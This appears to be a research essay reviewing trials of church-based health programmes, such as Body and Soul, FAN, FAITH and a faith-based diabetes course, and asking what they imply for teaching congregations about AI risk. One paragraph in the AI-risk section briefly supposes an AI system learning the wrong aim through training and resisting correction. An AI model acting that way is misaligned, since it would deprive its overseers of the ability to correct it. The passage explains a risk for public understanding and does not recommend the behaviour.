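# Lessons from congregation-based health outreach for communicating risks from advanced AI

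## Health outreach through congregations, and what AI risk would ask of it

Congregation-based health outreach is public health work done through churches, mosques, synagogues and other local religious communities that meet regularly. A health department, university or charity provides information, training or equipment, and the congregation provides a place, an audience and people the audience already knows. The work ranges from a single talk after a service to year-long courses on diet and exercise taught by church members. Health bodies have used it to promote cancer screening, blood-pressure checks, contraception and vaccination.

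Researchers have studied health outreach through congregations for decades. Their findings offer evidence on whether religious communities could help the public understand the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and take part in decisions about it. The answer depends on what the health programmes achieved and how well researchers measured the results.

### Why health bodies went to congregations

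The most obvious reason to do health outreach through congregations is that many people attend them. *Using Trauma Informed Principles in Health Communication* puts the number of congregations in the United States at about 384,000. *The Faith, Activity, and Nutrition (FAN) dissemination and implementation study* cites surveys in which 65% of American adults call themselves Christian and 62% of those Christians, or about four in ten adults, report attending services at least once or twice a month. Weekly attendance is higher among women, older people, poorer people and Black Americans, so churches are well placed to reach communities with high rates of chronic disease. In Britain, 81% of people in minority ethnic groups identify with a religion, according to *Engaging with faith communities to tackle ethnic health inequalities in the UK* (Mujong, Pierce and colleagues, 2026).

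Congregations also have halls, telephone lists, committees and volunteers. *Implementation outcomes and associated constructs from the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research* gives stable lay leadership and members' trust as reasons to work with churches, but it also lists limits: churches are not required to promote health, their main purpose is spiritual, and the volunteers who would run a programme have other commitments. In two of the British studies that Mujong and colleagues reviewed, some worshippers thought health promotion unsuitable for a place of worship, and in another project mosque committees overruled plans that the imam had accepted.

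Trust matters most where official medicine has lost it. The best-known American case is the syphilis study that the US Public Health Service began in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama. According to the CDC's *Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers enrolled 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it, never obtained informed consent, and told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin was the preferred treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it, and the study ended only after a press report in 1972. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, linked the disclosure to greater medical mistrust and fewer visits to doctors among older Black men. They estimated that it cut life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* treats the study as part of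 a longer history of mistrust. It also records that word of the study reached local men partly through houses of worship, so members' trust in their churches helped recruit men into a study that harmed them.

### Faith-placed and faith-based programmes

A faith-placed programme uses a congregation's building and audience for secular content. For instance, a nurse might give the same diabetes talk that she would give in a library. A faith-based programme draws on the congregation's beliefs, and members help run it. It might tie a session on diet to scripture about care of the body.

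Published studies use the labels loosely. In *Application of a faith-based integration tool* (2017), Saunders, Leak and colleagues scored 36 studies on a ten-point scale for how much they integrated faith with health. The average score was 5.75. Five of the studies included no religious practices and measured nothing about the participants' religion.

The term "faith-based" causes trouble partly because it combines two features that can occur separately, religious content and control by members. Lasater and colleagues devised a four-level scale that deals with this better. At the first level, the church is only a place to find participants. At the second, outsiders run the programme inside the church. At the third, trained members deliver a significant part of it, and at the fourth, they do so with substantial religious content. Flórez, Payán and colleagues (2020), in *Church-based interventions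 to address obesity among African Americans and Latinos*, could place 41 American studies on the scale. One was at the first level, 17 at the second, 10 at the third and 13 at the fourth.

They found no straightforward link between level and success. The upper two levels accounted for 12 of the 19 studies that improved weight or waist measurements, 4 of the 9 that improved diet and 6 of the 14 that raised physical activity. Since 23 of the 41 studies were at those levels, none of these shares is strong evidence that member control or religious content helps. The levels were also not randomly assigned, and churches that volunteer to run a programme themselves may differ from churches that lend a room.

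### The steps from message to outcome

For outreach through a religious leader to lead to action, an outside body must persuade the leader, the leader must speak about the subject, and members must hear the message, believe it, form an intention and act on it. In health work, the act must then improve somebody's health. Losses multiply across these steps. As an illustration, if each of the six steps up to action succeeded four times in five, all six would succeed only about one time in four.

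A study can measure outcomes at any of these points, and the early ones are cheaper to measure. Song, Blake-Hepburn and colleagues (2024), in *Public health partnerships with faith-based organizations to support vaccination uptake*, describe a World Vision scheme that trained 8,000 Christian leaders and went on to mobilise 400,000 across 50 countries. Those figures cover only the first step or two. Of the 167 vaccination initiatives in their review, 42 reported how many people they reached and 26 reported how many doses they gave. The middle steps often go unmeasured too. The FAN study cites a 2012 review in which only 28% of church-based health studies measured how much of the programme the churches delivered, and 9% checked whether they delivered it as designed. When a programme fails, its organisers may not know whether the message was weak or the sermon was never given.

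Stated intention is weaker evidence than recorded behaviour. Saying yes on a questionnaire takes no effort, and respondents may want to please the person giving it, who has often just taught the class. Even a sincere intention can fail because the journey is long or the clinic closes at five. A vaccination register isn't affected by anyone's wish to please. British studies show the gap between intention and behaviour. Mujong and colleagues found significant gains in knowledge and intention from some programmes, but fewer studies looked at behaviour. A trial of smoke-free homes that worked through mosques found little or no change in smoking behaviour, and polio vaccination in London's Jewish communities stayed low despite local efforts to raise it.

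### Why researchers randomise whole churches

To learn whether a programme caused a change, researchers need a comparison group that differs from the participants only by chance. If they randomly assigned individual members of a church, the comparison group would pick up part of the programme, because members hear the same sermons and eat at the same suppers. Cluster-randomised trials therefore randomly assign whole groups, such as churches or villages. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of hypertension interventions* (Chan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) combined eleven randomised trials in religious settings, nine of which used this design.

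When a trial assigns whole churches to its groups, each extra member adds less information than an unrelated person would, because people in one church tend to resemble each other in income, cooking and much else. The usual correction reduces the effective sample size based on how similar members of the same church are and how many of them each church contributes. Where a trial did not report this similarity, Chan and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.05. On that assumption, 400 people from ten churches of 40 provide about as much information as 136 unrelated people. The number of churches matters too. One of the eleven trials had only four churches in each group, few enough that one energetic pastor could change the result.

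### How good the evidence is

Song and colleagues gathered 167 vaccination initiatives and found published reports that faith leaders had improved uptake or confidence in 119 of them (71%). Most of these reports relied on interviews, press coverage, case studies, webinars and organisations' own accounts. Thirty-seven initiatives reported positive quantitative results, but only five of those were randomised trials. Seven initiatives reported mixed results, failure or low uptake. Song and colleagues were mapping the field and did not assess which strategies worked, so the 71% is only a count of favourable reports. They warn of publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, and add that partners may report good results to keep their funding. Saunders and colleagues suspected the same bias when 32 of their 36 studies had positive results. In *Health Programs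 in Faith-Based Organizations*, DeHaven, Hunter and colleagues (2004) had already found 53 articles that described a programme and only 28 that reported its effects.

Diet and weight programmes have a stronger trial record, but stricter studies find success less often. Lancaster, Carter-Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Obesity interventions in African American faith-based organizations*, reviewed 27 articles. All ten pilot studies, most of which had no comparison group, reported some improvement, while seven of the twelve randomised trials found a statistically significant change. Flórez and colleagues show a similar drop. Of 27 studies that measured weight, waist or body mass index, 19 found a significant change, but only seven found that participants changed significantly more than a comparison group. Some of the studies had no such group. People who sign up for a weight-loss course have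 usually already decided to lose weight, so a before-and-after measurement overstates the course's effect.

The effects are also small. Williams, Abu Farsakh and colleagues (2024), in *How effective are church-based weight-loss interventions among Black adults?*, found that most of 15 studies reported statistically significant but small weight loss. Nine of the 15 were pilots, and none followed people for longer than a year. Maynard (2017), in *Faith-Based Institutions as Venues for Obesity Prevention*, found favourable results in all eleven studies that measured weight, but judged most of those studies too small, too short or too depleted by dropouts to be conclusive. Flórez and colleagues expect effects to stay small however the programmes are redesigned, because people spend only a little of their week at church.

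Chan and colleagues found that systolic blood pressure (the upper figure in a reading) fell by an average of 0.78 millimetres of mercury, too little to distinguish from no effect. In groups whose average pressure was already high, at 140 or above, it fell by 6.23. Most of the trials had not selected people with high blood pressure, so many participants had little room to improve. Sanusi, Elsey and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiovascular health promotion*, found an average fall of 2.98 at three months after a programme and 0.65 at twelve months. The two figures may come from different trials, so they are only weak evidence that benefits fade. The randomised evidence as a whole suggests that church programmes can somewhat improve weight, diet and high blood pressure in the people who join them, mostly over a year or less.

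This evidence is less informative about other groups. Ten of the eleven blood-pressure trials were in American churches, and in 35 of the 43 obesity studies, more than 70% of the participants were women. In *Sketching the landscape*, Boutros, Beecroft and colleagues (2025) looked for partnerships between congregations and health bodies across several wealthy countries and again found mostly American research. Hardly anyone has looked for backfire, where an effort moves people away from its aim or lowers trust in those who took part. Mujong and colleagues found no British study that examined unintended harm. *The perspectives of Lagos faith-institution leaders on health*, an interview study in Nigeria, lists harms that still need investigation, including stigma and the treatment of medical conditions as purely spiritual ones.

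### Co-optation

Religious organisations deliver much of the outreach in these partnerships but make fewer of the decisions. In the vaccination initiatives that Song and colleagues reviewed, they supplied 28.5% of the people delivering the programmes, a larger share than public health or medical staff. They led 14 of the 167 initiatives, while public health agencies conceived and designed 58 and the partners led 63 together. Religious organisations were the funders in 4 of 162 entries, and governments were the funders in 49.

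Such figures raise the question of co-optation. The classic treatment is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. Selznick held that an organisation co-opts outsiders when it takes them into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. It may do this formally, by giving them a visible place while it keeps the power, or informally, by yielding real influence to a group strong enough to damage it. The Authority yielded influence to the valley's established farming interests, which then changed its agricultural policy in their favour.

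Co-optation now more often refers to the opposite worry, that a strong organisation absorbs a weaker one. An outside organisation co-opts a congregation when it uses the congregation's trust or leaders for its own ends without giving the congregation real control. A health department can pay for every leaflet without co-opting a congregation, provided that the congregation can refuse the project, change the message or stop. Published studies seldom give enough detail to judge whether co-optation has happened. Mujong and colleagues found that British projects rarely specified how the partners shared decisions, and that the congregations clearly set the priorities themselves in only one of 16.

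### Risks from advanced AI, and what outreach might seek

Risks from advanced AI are large-scale harms that highly capable AI systems could cause or make possible. People could misuse such systems, for example to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Developers could also lose control of a system. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, even when it isn't what the developers wanted. A sufficiently capable system that had learned the wrong aim might resist correction. Power could also become concentrated, because a government or company that can replace soldiers, officials or employees with AI needs the cooperation of fewer people. Specialists disagree about how likely these outcomes are and how soon they could come. AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that determine how AI is built and used.

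Outreach on these risks may aim for understanding, so that members of a congregation can describe the main dangers and know where experts disagree. Organisers can measure this with questions before and after a session, and members need not take any further action. Outreach may also aim for public participation, such as commenting to a regulator or attending a hearing, which leaves a record, as vaccination does. Organisers may also want support for a particular policy, such as a licensing law for AI developers. This means asking a pastor or imam to lend personal standing to a position on which well-informed members may disagree. Co-optation is a greater danger here because the outside body has usually chosen its position before anyone in the congregation has discussed the question.

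## Body and Soul: a diet programme with and without researchers' support

Body and Soul is a programme that encourages members of Black American churches to eat more fruit and vegetables. Researchers first tested it in churches that had help from outside staff, and later studied churches that ran it almost alone. Its history shows what can happen when a health body gives congregations a tested programme and then leaves them to run it themselves. Anyone who writes a course on AI risk for congregations will also have to choose whether to just post the materials or stay to help.

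### The four parts

The programme grew out of two earlier church trials. According to CDC's *Body and Soul Healthy Lifestyle Program*, one, Black Churches United for Better Health, changed the food at church events, sought church leaders' support and handed out educational materials. The other, Eat for Life, relied on counselling. According to figures collected in *Evaluating the dissemination of Body & Soul* (Allicock, Campbell and colleagues, 2012), members in the first trial ate 0.85 more servings of fruit and vegetables a day than the comparison group, and members in the second ate 1.38 more. The university teams behind the trials then worked with the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute, a federal research agency, to combine the methods.

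The National Cancer Institute's guide for churches sets a target of five to nine servings of fruit and vegetables a day. Churches work towards this target through four activities, which the designers call pillars.

The pastor gives the programme standing by mentioning health in sermons, setting an example and asking for changes in how the church serves food. Each church chooses its own educational activities, such as cooking classes, tastings and health fairs, which teach members why diet matters and let them try unfamiliar foods.

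Changes to the food served at church can affect people who never attend a class. If the hospitality committee replaces the doughnuts at Sunday breakfast with fruit, everyone there is offered fruit. Tennessee State University's *Body & Soul Program* lists at least one such policy change among the programme's requirements.

Peer counselling is the most demanding part of the programme for a church. Volunteers learn motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor mostly listens and helps people find their own reasons and ways to change. Members who want help then talk with a volunteer by telephone or in person. According to the Tennessee summary, volunteers should have at least two of these conversations with each member.

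### The original trial and the national launch

In *Body and Soul*, Resnicow, Campbell and colleagues (2004) tested the combined programme in a cluster-randomised trial. They recruited 16 churches. *Body, Soul and Spirit, an adaptation of two evidence-based interventions*, a later Nigerian trial protocol, reports that they randomly assigned 15. Of the 1,022 members who filled in a questionnaire at the start, 864 (85%) filled in another six months later. American Cancer Society staff trained the churches and gave them technical assistance, ongoing outside help with planning, training and running a programme. The university researchers had a limited role.

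At six months, members of the programme churches reported eating significantly more fruit and vegetables than members of the comparison churches. The gain was 0.7 servings a day when researchers asked two questions, one about fruit and one about vegetables, and 1.4 servings when they used a list of 17 items. In the programme churches, 63% of members had attended a programme event and 65% had talked with a peer counsellor.

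In September 2004 the National Cancer Institute announced the national launch of the programme, which it presented as proven. However, the evidence came from churches that could call on Cancer Society staff. The national version consisted of free printed materials and a DVD for training peer counsellors, which had not been part of the original trial. Churches could order the materials and begin, but the Institute offered no technical assistance. It advertised the programme on radio and television with the gospel singer Vicki Winans.

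### Churches on their own

In 2006 Allicock and her colleagues tested whether this version worked. Of 319 churches that had asked for the materials, 119 were large enough, in the right areas and not already running a nutrition programme. The researchers enrolled the first 16 they could reach that agreed to take part, and randomly assigned churches to start at once or wait six months. After dropouts and replacements, the analysis included eight churches that started at once and seven that waited.

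At six months, members of the churches that had started the programme reported 4.7 servings a day on a nine-item questionnaire, and members of the waiting churches reported 4.4. The P value was 0.38, so if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 38 times in 100. On the two-question measure the figures were 5.9 and 5.6, and this difference was not significant either.

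The study was too imprecise to show that the original effect had disappeared, though its result is often read that way. On the two-question measure, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) ran from a loss of 0.1 servings to a gain of 0.7, which equals the gain in the original trial. Only 54% of the 1,033 members who completed the first survey completed the second, a much higher dropout rate than in the original trial. By chance, the churches randomly assigned to start at once had richer, better-educated members who already ate more fruit and vegetables, so they may have had less room to improve. The researchers adjusted for the difference in starting diets.

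The evidence on what the churches did is clearer. Only one of the eight began all four parts of the programme, although the others began at least two. About the same share of members attended an event as in the original trial (61% against 63%). A far smaller share talked with a peer counsellor than the 65% in the original trial, though Allicock and colleagues give two different figures, 31% in their results and 11% in their discussion.

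Each church joined willingly, after a member heard the advertisement, ordered the materials and asked the pastor for permission to start. One coordinator said that all you had to do was "open the box and get started", but running the programme took much more planning than the coordinators had expected. The few people who volunteered for it were already running other ministries. Some pastors gave permission but little other support. Most coordinators wanted to discuss problems with a researcher or a church that had run the programme before. All but one of those interviewed intended to continue, but a year after the start they described only sporadic events about healthy eating.

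### Eight more churches, 2008–2010

A second study of churches that received little help came from a trial on another subject. Allicock, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting Fruit and Vegetable Consumption Among Members of Black Churches*, randomly assigned 19 churches in Michigan and North Carolina either to a programme on bowel cancer screening and exercise or to Body and Soul, which was included to give the comparison churches something useful to do. One of the nine Body and Soul churches withdrew. The other eight had a single two-hour meeting with research staff, who explained the programme's parts and the resources it would need.

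Among 302 members aged 50 or over, average intake rose by 0.35 servings a day on the two-question measure (P = .04) and by 0.14 on the nine-item measure (P = .63). Only the first increase is statistically significant. Neither can show that the programme worked, because the researchers reported only the change within the eight churches and had no untreated churches to compare diets with.

The researchers also report reach, the share of eligible members who took part, as 41.4% in the abstract and 32% in the text. Both figures use the same denominator, the 730 eligible members of the six churches with usable records. The higher figure comes from dividing all 302 participants by 730. But none of the six churches supplied more than 44 participants, so together they supplied at most 264. The higher figure therefore seems to include participants from all eight churches but eligible members from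 only six, so 32% is the better estimate.

Peer counselling failed again. Seven churches trained a total of 26 volunteers, but only two of the churches offered counselling, and 13% of participants talked with a counsellor. Some members did not want to discuss personal matters with a fellow member, a drawback of the familiarity that makes congregations attractive to health bodies. Only four churches changed the food they served. Coordinators said that they had too little time and help and that members lacked interest, and some coordinators were not confident enough to promote the programme. The pastors had decided to join, and Allicock and colleagues suggest that whole congregations may need to make that decision.

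In both studies, members who remembered Body and Soul events reported eating more fruit and vegetables than those who did not, but it is doubtful that this shows the events worked. In the eight churches, people who remembered events but had attended none reported 5.05 servings a day, while people who had attended one reported 3.62. The 2006 study has a similar pattern, although only 11 people there remembered events without attending any. Members who already care about diet are probably more likely to notice a poster about it.

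### A year of telephone calls in South Carolina

In the Faith, Activity and Nutrition programme, by contrast, outside staff stayed in touch with the churches. A committee of three to five members tries to change the church itself by providing healthy food and exercise at events, setting guidelines, spreading messages and enlisting the pastor. The programme has no peer counselling.

Wilcox, Parrott and colleagues (2013), in *The faith, activity, and nutrition program*, first tested the programme in a randomised trial with 1,257 members of 74 African Methodist Episcopal churches. The programme churches received a day of training for their committees, another for their cooks, a stipend, and 15 months of mailings and telephone calls. In the main analysis, which kept everyone in the group their church was randomly assigned to, members reported slightly more leisure-time exercise, but there was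 no effect on fruit and vegetable intake or blood pressure. A small effect on intake appeared when the researchers looked only at people who had completed the measurements, who may well have been the keener members. Later papers on the programme nonetheless describe it as having raised fruit and vegetable intake.

In the next trial, reported in *Faith, Activity, and Nutrition Randomized Dissemination and Implementation Study*, Wilcox, Saunders and colleagues invited all 132 churches in Fairfield County, a poor rural area where most residents are Black. Recruitment took seven months, almost 700 telephone calls and 183 visits. The researchers randomly assigned 59 churches, with two entering the programme for every one that would wait a year. Local people trained by the university gave each church committee a day's training, then telephoned the coordinator up to eight times and the pastor up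 to four times over the year. They completed 92% of the planned calls.

The churches did much of what the programme asked. Towards the end of the year, the researchers surveyed 1,308 people at 54 churches. Members of programme churches averaged 2.71 on a four-point scale of how often they heard messages about healthy eating, compared with 1.48 for members of churches still waiting for the programme. The gap in pastors' support for healthy eating was almost as large.

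Diet differed much less. In programme churches, 27.2% of members met the guideline for fruit and vegetables, against 24.2% in the waiting churches (P = .27). A smaller share of members in programme churches were inactive, exercising for less than ten minutes a week (9.8% against 15.7%, P = .02), but similar shares met the full exercise guideline. All these figures are self-reported. The researchers surveyed members only once, after the programme had begun, so they could not measure change. They also counted only whether a person ate at least five cups of fruit and vegetables a day, which misses an increase from two cups to four.

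The churches lost about half of their gains during a second year without calls. In *The Faith, Activity, and Nutrition (FAN) dissemination and implementation study*, coordinators rated how far their churches were putting the programme into practice, again out of four. The average for healthy eating rose from 2.30 before training to 3.15 at 12 months, then fell to 2.72 at 24 months. For physical activity, it rose from 1.70 to 2.77, then fell to 2.24. At 24 months, 97% of churches still met the researchers' standard for at least one part of the healthy-eating programme, and 58% did so for physical activity. The 97% overstates the programme's effect, because the churches were already serving fruit and vegetables often before it began.

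These ratings come from the people in charge of the programme and describe what churches did, which may not reflect what members ate. By then the waiting churches had started the programme too, so the researchers had no comparison group. The churches also weren't entirely on their own in the second year, since staff still emailed them new materials every month.

In *Barriers and Facilitators to 24-Month Maintenance*, Day, Bernhart and Wilcox (2024) asked pastors and coordinators in these churches, and in 81 Methodist churches that joined later, what had made the programme hard to continue. For healthy eating, the most common answer was that members resisted giving up familiar food. Other answers were lack of time, low interest and, in the Methodist churches, changes of leadership. One respondent, whose church had replaced its leaders from the head pastor down, said the programme "disappeared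 as a result".

### Support, content or measurement?

Allicock and colleagues blamed the weak 2006 results mainly on poor delivery and recommended more technical assistance. The three main studies of Body and Soul fit that explanation, at least for peer counselling.

| Study | Outside help | Comparison for diet | Gain in daily servings, two questions | Gain in daily servings, longer questionnaire | Members who talked with a peer counsellor |
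|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnicow and colleagues, original trial | Training and continuing help from Cancer Society staff | Other churches, assigned by chance | 0.7 | 1.4 | 65% |
| Allicock and colleagues, 2006 | Free materials and very little else | Waiting churches, assigned by chance | 0.3, not significant | 0.3, not significant | 11% or 31% |
| Allicock and colleagues, 2008–2010 | One two-hour meeting | None | 0.35 | 0.14, not significant | 13% |

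Other programme staff reached the same view from experience. Evans and Hudson (2014), in *Engaging the Community to Improve Nutrition and Physical Activity*, describe a New Jersey version that added monthly training and a permanent staff member whom churches could call. They wrote to more than 200 houses of worship, but only 19 joined, and the paper reports no results for diet.

The South Carolina trials provide good randomised evidence that training and regular calls get a church to act, but much weaker evidence that members then eat differently. Twelve calls of about ten minutes add up to only two hours a year, no more than the single meeting that the eight Body and Soul churches had, although the South Carolina committees also had a full day of training. Calls spread over a year can reach a coordinator when a volunteer drops out or a new pastor arrives. For a course on AI risk, the trials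 suggest that regular contact would make the sessions more likely to take place, but they leave open whether anyone would learn from them.

*A Community-Driven Implementation of the Body and Soul Program in Churches* (Pinsker, Enzler and colleagues, 2017) reports on 20 Minnesota churches that had monthly meetings with university and community staff, cooking demonstrations by study staff and a share of $24,000 a year. Members reported eating about two more servings of fruit and vegetables a week, or nearly 0.3 a day, and slightly more salad. This increase was no larger than in the churches that had almost no help. The project had no comparison group of its own, and only 61% of participants completed both surveys.

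Peer counselling was the clearest difference between the original trial and the later ones, but the evidence that it explains their different results is mixed. In 2006, members who had talked with a counsellor reported eating more fruit and vegetables on the two-question measure, but neither the number nor the quality of conversations made a detectable difference. In the 2008–2010 study, talking with a counsellor had no relationship with diet. CDC credits most of the benefit in the original trial to educational materials and church-wide events.

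Differences in content explain little of the gap between the Body and Soul studies, because all three used the same four parts. The DVD may have trained counsellors less well than whatever the original trial used, but that would also be a loss of support. These studies cannot show whether religious content matters, because the programme linked health to faith throughout. Content complicates the comparison with South Carolina, where the programme dropped counselling and added exercise. Some of the South Carolina content may suit churches with few volunteers. Bernhart, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *Program Implementation and Church Members' Health Behaviors in a Countywide Study*, found that members ate more fruit and vegetables where coordinators reported serving them more often at events that were already scheduled. This is only a correlation, and congregations that already like fruit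 may serve more of it.

Part of the apparent collapse comes from a change in measurement. The original gain of 1.4 servings was measured with a 17-item questionnaire, and the later gain of 0.3 with a nine-item one. On the two questions that all three studies asked, the gain roughly halved, from 0.7 to about 0.3. All of these figures are self-reported, and members who have talked about vegetables with a counsellor from their own church may want to please that person. Far more members had such conversations in the original trial, so some of its larger gain could be a difference in what members reported rather than in what they ate.

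The difference in researchers' support remains the most likely reason that the later churches delivered less of the programme. How much that support changes what members eat is still unknown, because none of these studies gave every church the same materials and then randomly chose which would also receive continuing help.

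## Blood pressure and diabetes classes: does religious content add anything?

The Body and Soul trials left open whether religious content makes a difference. Research on high blood pressure and diabetes comes closer to answering this, because a few teams have taught much the same course with and without scripture. Their results could help anyone preparing a course on AI risk for congregations decide whether to teach a secular course in the church hall or rebuild it around the congregation's beliefs.

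### The FAITH trial

FAITH (Faith-Based Approaches in the Treatment of Hypertension) was a cluster-randomised trial in 32 New York churches with mostly Black members (Schoenthaler, Lancaster and colleagues, 2015, *The FAITH Trial*). All 373 participants had uncontrolled high blood pressure, with an average reading of 152 over 86. Their average age was 63, and three-quarters were women. About 95% took blood pressure medication, but 79% said they did not take it as prescribed. Thirty of the churches already had a health ministry.

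In half the churches, members met for 11 weekly 90-minute sessions on diet, exercise, stress and medication, which included prayer, scripture and discussion of faith. Fellow members with two days of training led the sessions, then held three monthly motivational interviews with each participant, a style of counselling also used in Body and Soul. The other churches also held 11 weekly sessions, but only one dealt with blood pressure. Outside experts led these sessions, and the other ten covered subjects such as fire safety and Alzheimer's disease. Average attendance was almost the same, at 58% and 56%, according to TCTMD's *Church-Based Lifestyle Intervention Shows Promise for Lowering BP in Hypertensive African-Americans*.

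After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 16.5 millimetres of mercury in the churches with the full course and by 10.7 in the others. PACE-CME's *Greater reduction in SBP with church-based lifestyle intervention in black communities* (2018) gives the difference as 5.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 10.99, so the true benefit could be anywhere from trivial to nearly twice the estimate. The researchers found no significant difference in diastolic pressure (the lower figure in a reading) or in mean arterial pressure, which combines the two.

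At nine months the difference in systolic pressure was 5.21 mmHg in favor of the churches with the full course, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 10.80 to a disadvantage of 0.39. The estimate had barely changed since six months, and pressure in those churches was slightly lower than it had been then. Orner, a family doctor who reviewed the trial, thought the effect was waning, but that reads too much into the loss of statistical significance. At nine months, 57.0% of participants in the full-course churches had their blood pressure under control, compared with 48.8% in the other churches, a difference that chance could explain. Missing data are a bigger worry, since 29% of participants had incomplete records at six months.

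Blood pressure probably fell so much in the comparison churches because the researchers enrolled people whose pressure was high when they measured it, and an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. Without a comparison group, they might have credited the full course with the whole 16.5-point drop among its participants, about three times its estimated effect.

FAITH tested a whole package, so it cannot isolate the effect of the religious content. The churches that did better had 11 sessions on blood pressure instead of one, as well as private interviews and teachers from their own congregation. Both groups met weekly, so company and general attention are unlikely explanations, but the ten extra sessions might well have helped without any scripture. Better use of medication could also account for some of the effect. Most participants were not taking their tablets as prescribed,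 and as Orner points out, the researchers did not track changes in medication.

A trial in Los Angeles barbershops gives some sense of how much the medical content matters. Pharmacists worked with barbers to treat Black men with high blood pressure, and systolic pressure fell by 27 millimetres of mercury over six months, against 9 in the comparison group. That difference is about three times the one in FAITH. In an editorial reported by TCTMD, Sussman and Heisler attribute the larger effect partly to the pharmacists, who could manage medication, and partly to differences in the participants and how engaged they were.

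### One diabetes course, with and without scripture

*Better Me Within Randomized Trial* (Kitzman, Mamun and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to isolating religious content. It studied 221 overweight Black women without diabetes in 11 churches in and around Dallas. Every church taught the Diabetes Prevention Program, a standard American course that aims for a 7% weight loss and 150 minutes of exercise a week. The course had 16 weekly sessions followed by six months of less frequent meetings. Women from each congregation led it after eight hours of training, whichever version their church received.

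Six churches, with 119 women, used a version with five additions that supported each week's lesson: an opening 15-minute sermon from the pastor or an associate, a verse to memorise, a faith activity, "promises to remember", and scripture with prayer. The other five churches, with 102 women, taught the standard course. On Lasater and colleagues' four-level scale, this compares the third level with the fourth.

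The women lost an average of 4.9 pounds (2.2 kilograms) by four months and 5.6 pounds by ten months. Both groups lost weight. After statistical adjustment, women in the standard course had lost between 3.3 and 5.0 pounds at the two measurements. The faith-based churches may therefore have done slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant at either point. Diet, exercise and blood pressure improved about equally in both groups.

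The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had assumed a correlation of 0.03 between women in the same church, but it was 0.06. After the correction for cluster trials, the 221 women gave about as much information as 103 unrelated people. A rough calculation from the published spread of results suggests that the trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit from religious content only if it added four or five pounds of weight loss at four months, and six or seven at ten months. That is about as much as the average woman lost in total. The result makes an extra ten pounds very unlikely, but an extra two or three is still possible and would be worthwhile on a course that achieves about five.

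Kitzman and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result. Women who attended at least 15 sessions of the faith-based course lost 6.1 pounds more by four months than the other participants, and by ten months they had lost 5.8% of their weight. This is weak evidence that the religious content helped. The researchers randomly assigned churches to a version of the course, but the women decided how often to come, and those who hardly missed a week were probably the most determined. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 15 sessions afterwards, by looking for the attendance that went with a 5% weight loss. A fairer comparison would be with women who attended the standard course just as often, though even then the two versions might have kept different kinds of people.

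The religious additions also made the pastor a messenger. A pastor who preaches on health every week shows that the church backs the course, and women might respond to that whatever the sermon contains. If the faith-based version did help a little, the trial could not separate the effect of the religious content from that of the pastor's presence.

### Other attempts at the comparison

*Impacts of Diabetes Self-Management Education and Support Programs in Hispanic Church Settings* (Wilmoth, Carrillo-McCracken and colleagues, 2024) compared faith-based and faith-placed classes for people who already had type 2 diabetes. The analysis covered 271 people in 16 churches in San Antonio, Texas. Both groups were offered the same six sessions on managing diabetes. In the faith-based group, church members taught these sessions and added a sermon and seven Bible studies on food, exercise and care of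 the body. In the faith-placed group, health department staff taught the diabetes sessions, and researchers filled the other seven weeks with first aid and safety.

At six months, average blood sugar, measured by the HbA1c test, was 0.3 percentage points lower in the faith-based group. The difference had disappeared by nine months, and neither group had changed significantly from its own starting level. Wilmoth and colleagues compared the groups on six outcomes at three follow-ups, and this was the only significant difference in the 18 comparisons. Because blood sugar was the main outcome, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a difference in one of the others. But the groups also had different teachers, and the Bible studies gave the faith-based group seven more sessions on health. The design therefore doesn't support the paper's suggestion that a spiritual dimension may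 improve results.

Keeping religion out of the secular version is also hard. In *Project Joy* (2001), researchers assigned 16 churches with 529 women to a standard course on diet and exercise, the same course with spiritual content, or self-help. The women in the standard course added spiritual content themselves, and the first two groups were so similar that the researchers merged them. Something similar may have happened in Dallas, where church members taught the standard course to one another. If so, the two versions would be more alike than their descriptions suggest, and comparing them would understate any benefit from religious content.

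One small study suggests that religious content does help. *A systematic review of lifestyle interventions for chronic diseases in rural communities* describes a ten-week pilot with 35 Black women in South Carolina, in which a spiritually based course reduced body mass index more than a secular one. The review reports the difference as significant at the 1% level, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 5%, and neither figure is reliable with so few women.

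### Surface and deep adaptation

Resnicow, whose team ran the original Body and Soul trial, distinguished two ways of fitting a health programme to a culture. Surface adaptation changes what people see and hear, such as the pictures, setting, language and food. Deep adaptation changes the reasons the programme gives, so that they draw on what the audience already believes and values. *A culturally tailored community gardening approach to improving physical activity* has examples of both. The organisers made surface changes by holding workshops in a church, using pictures of Black families and choosing Black women as teachers. They also adapted the programme at the deep level, by presenting staying healthy as a way to remain able to care for one's family and community.

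Religious content can be surface or deep adaptation. A Bible verse printed at the top of an ordinary diet sheet is surface adaptation. The San Antonio Bible studies went deeper by teaching that the body is God's temple, which gives believers a reason to look after it that a secular leaflet lacks. With AI risk, translating a leaflet and adding a photograph of the local mosque would be surface adaptation. A deep adaptation might start from what the tradition teaches about human responsibility and use it to discuss which decisions people may hand over to a machine.

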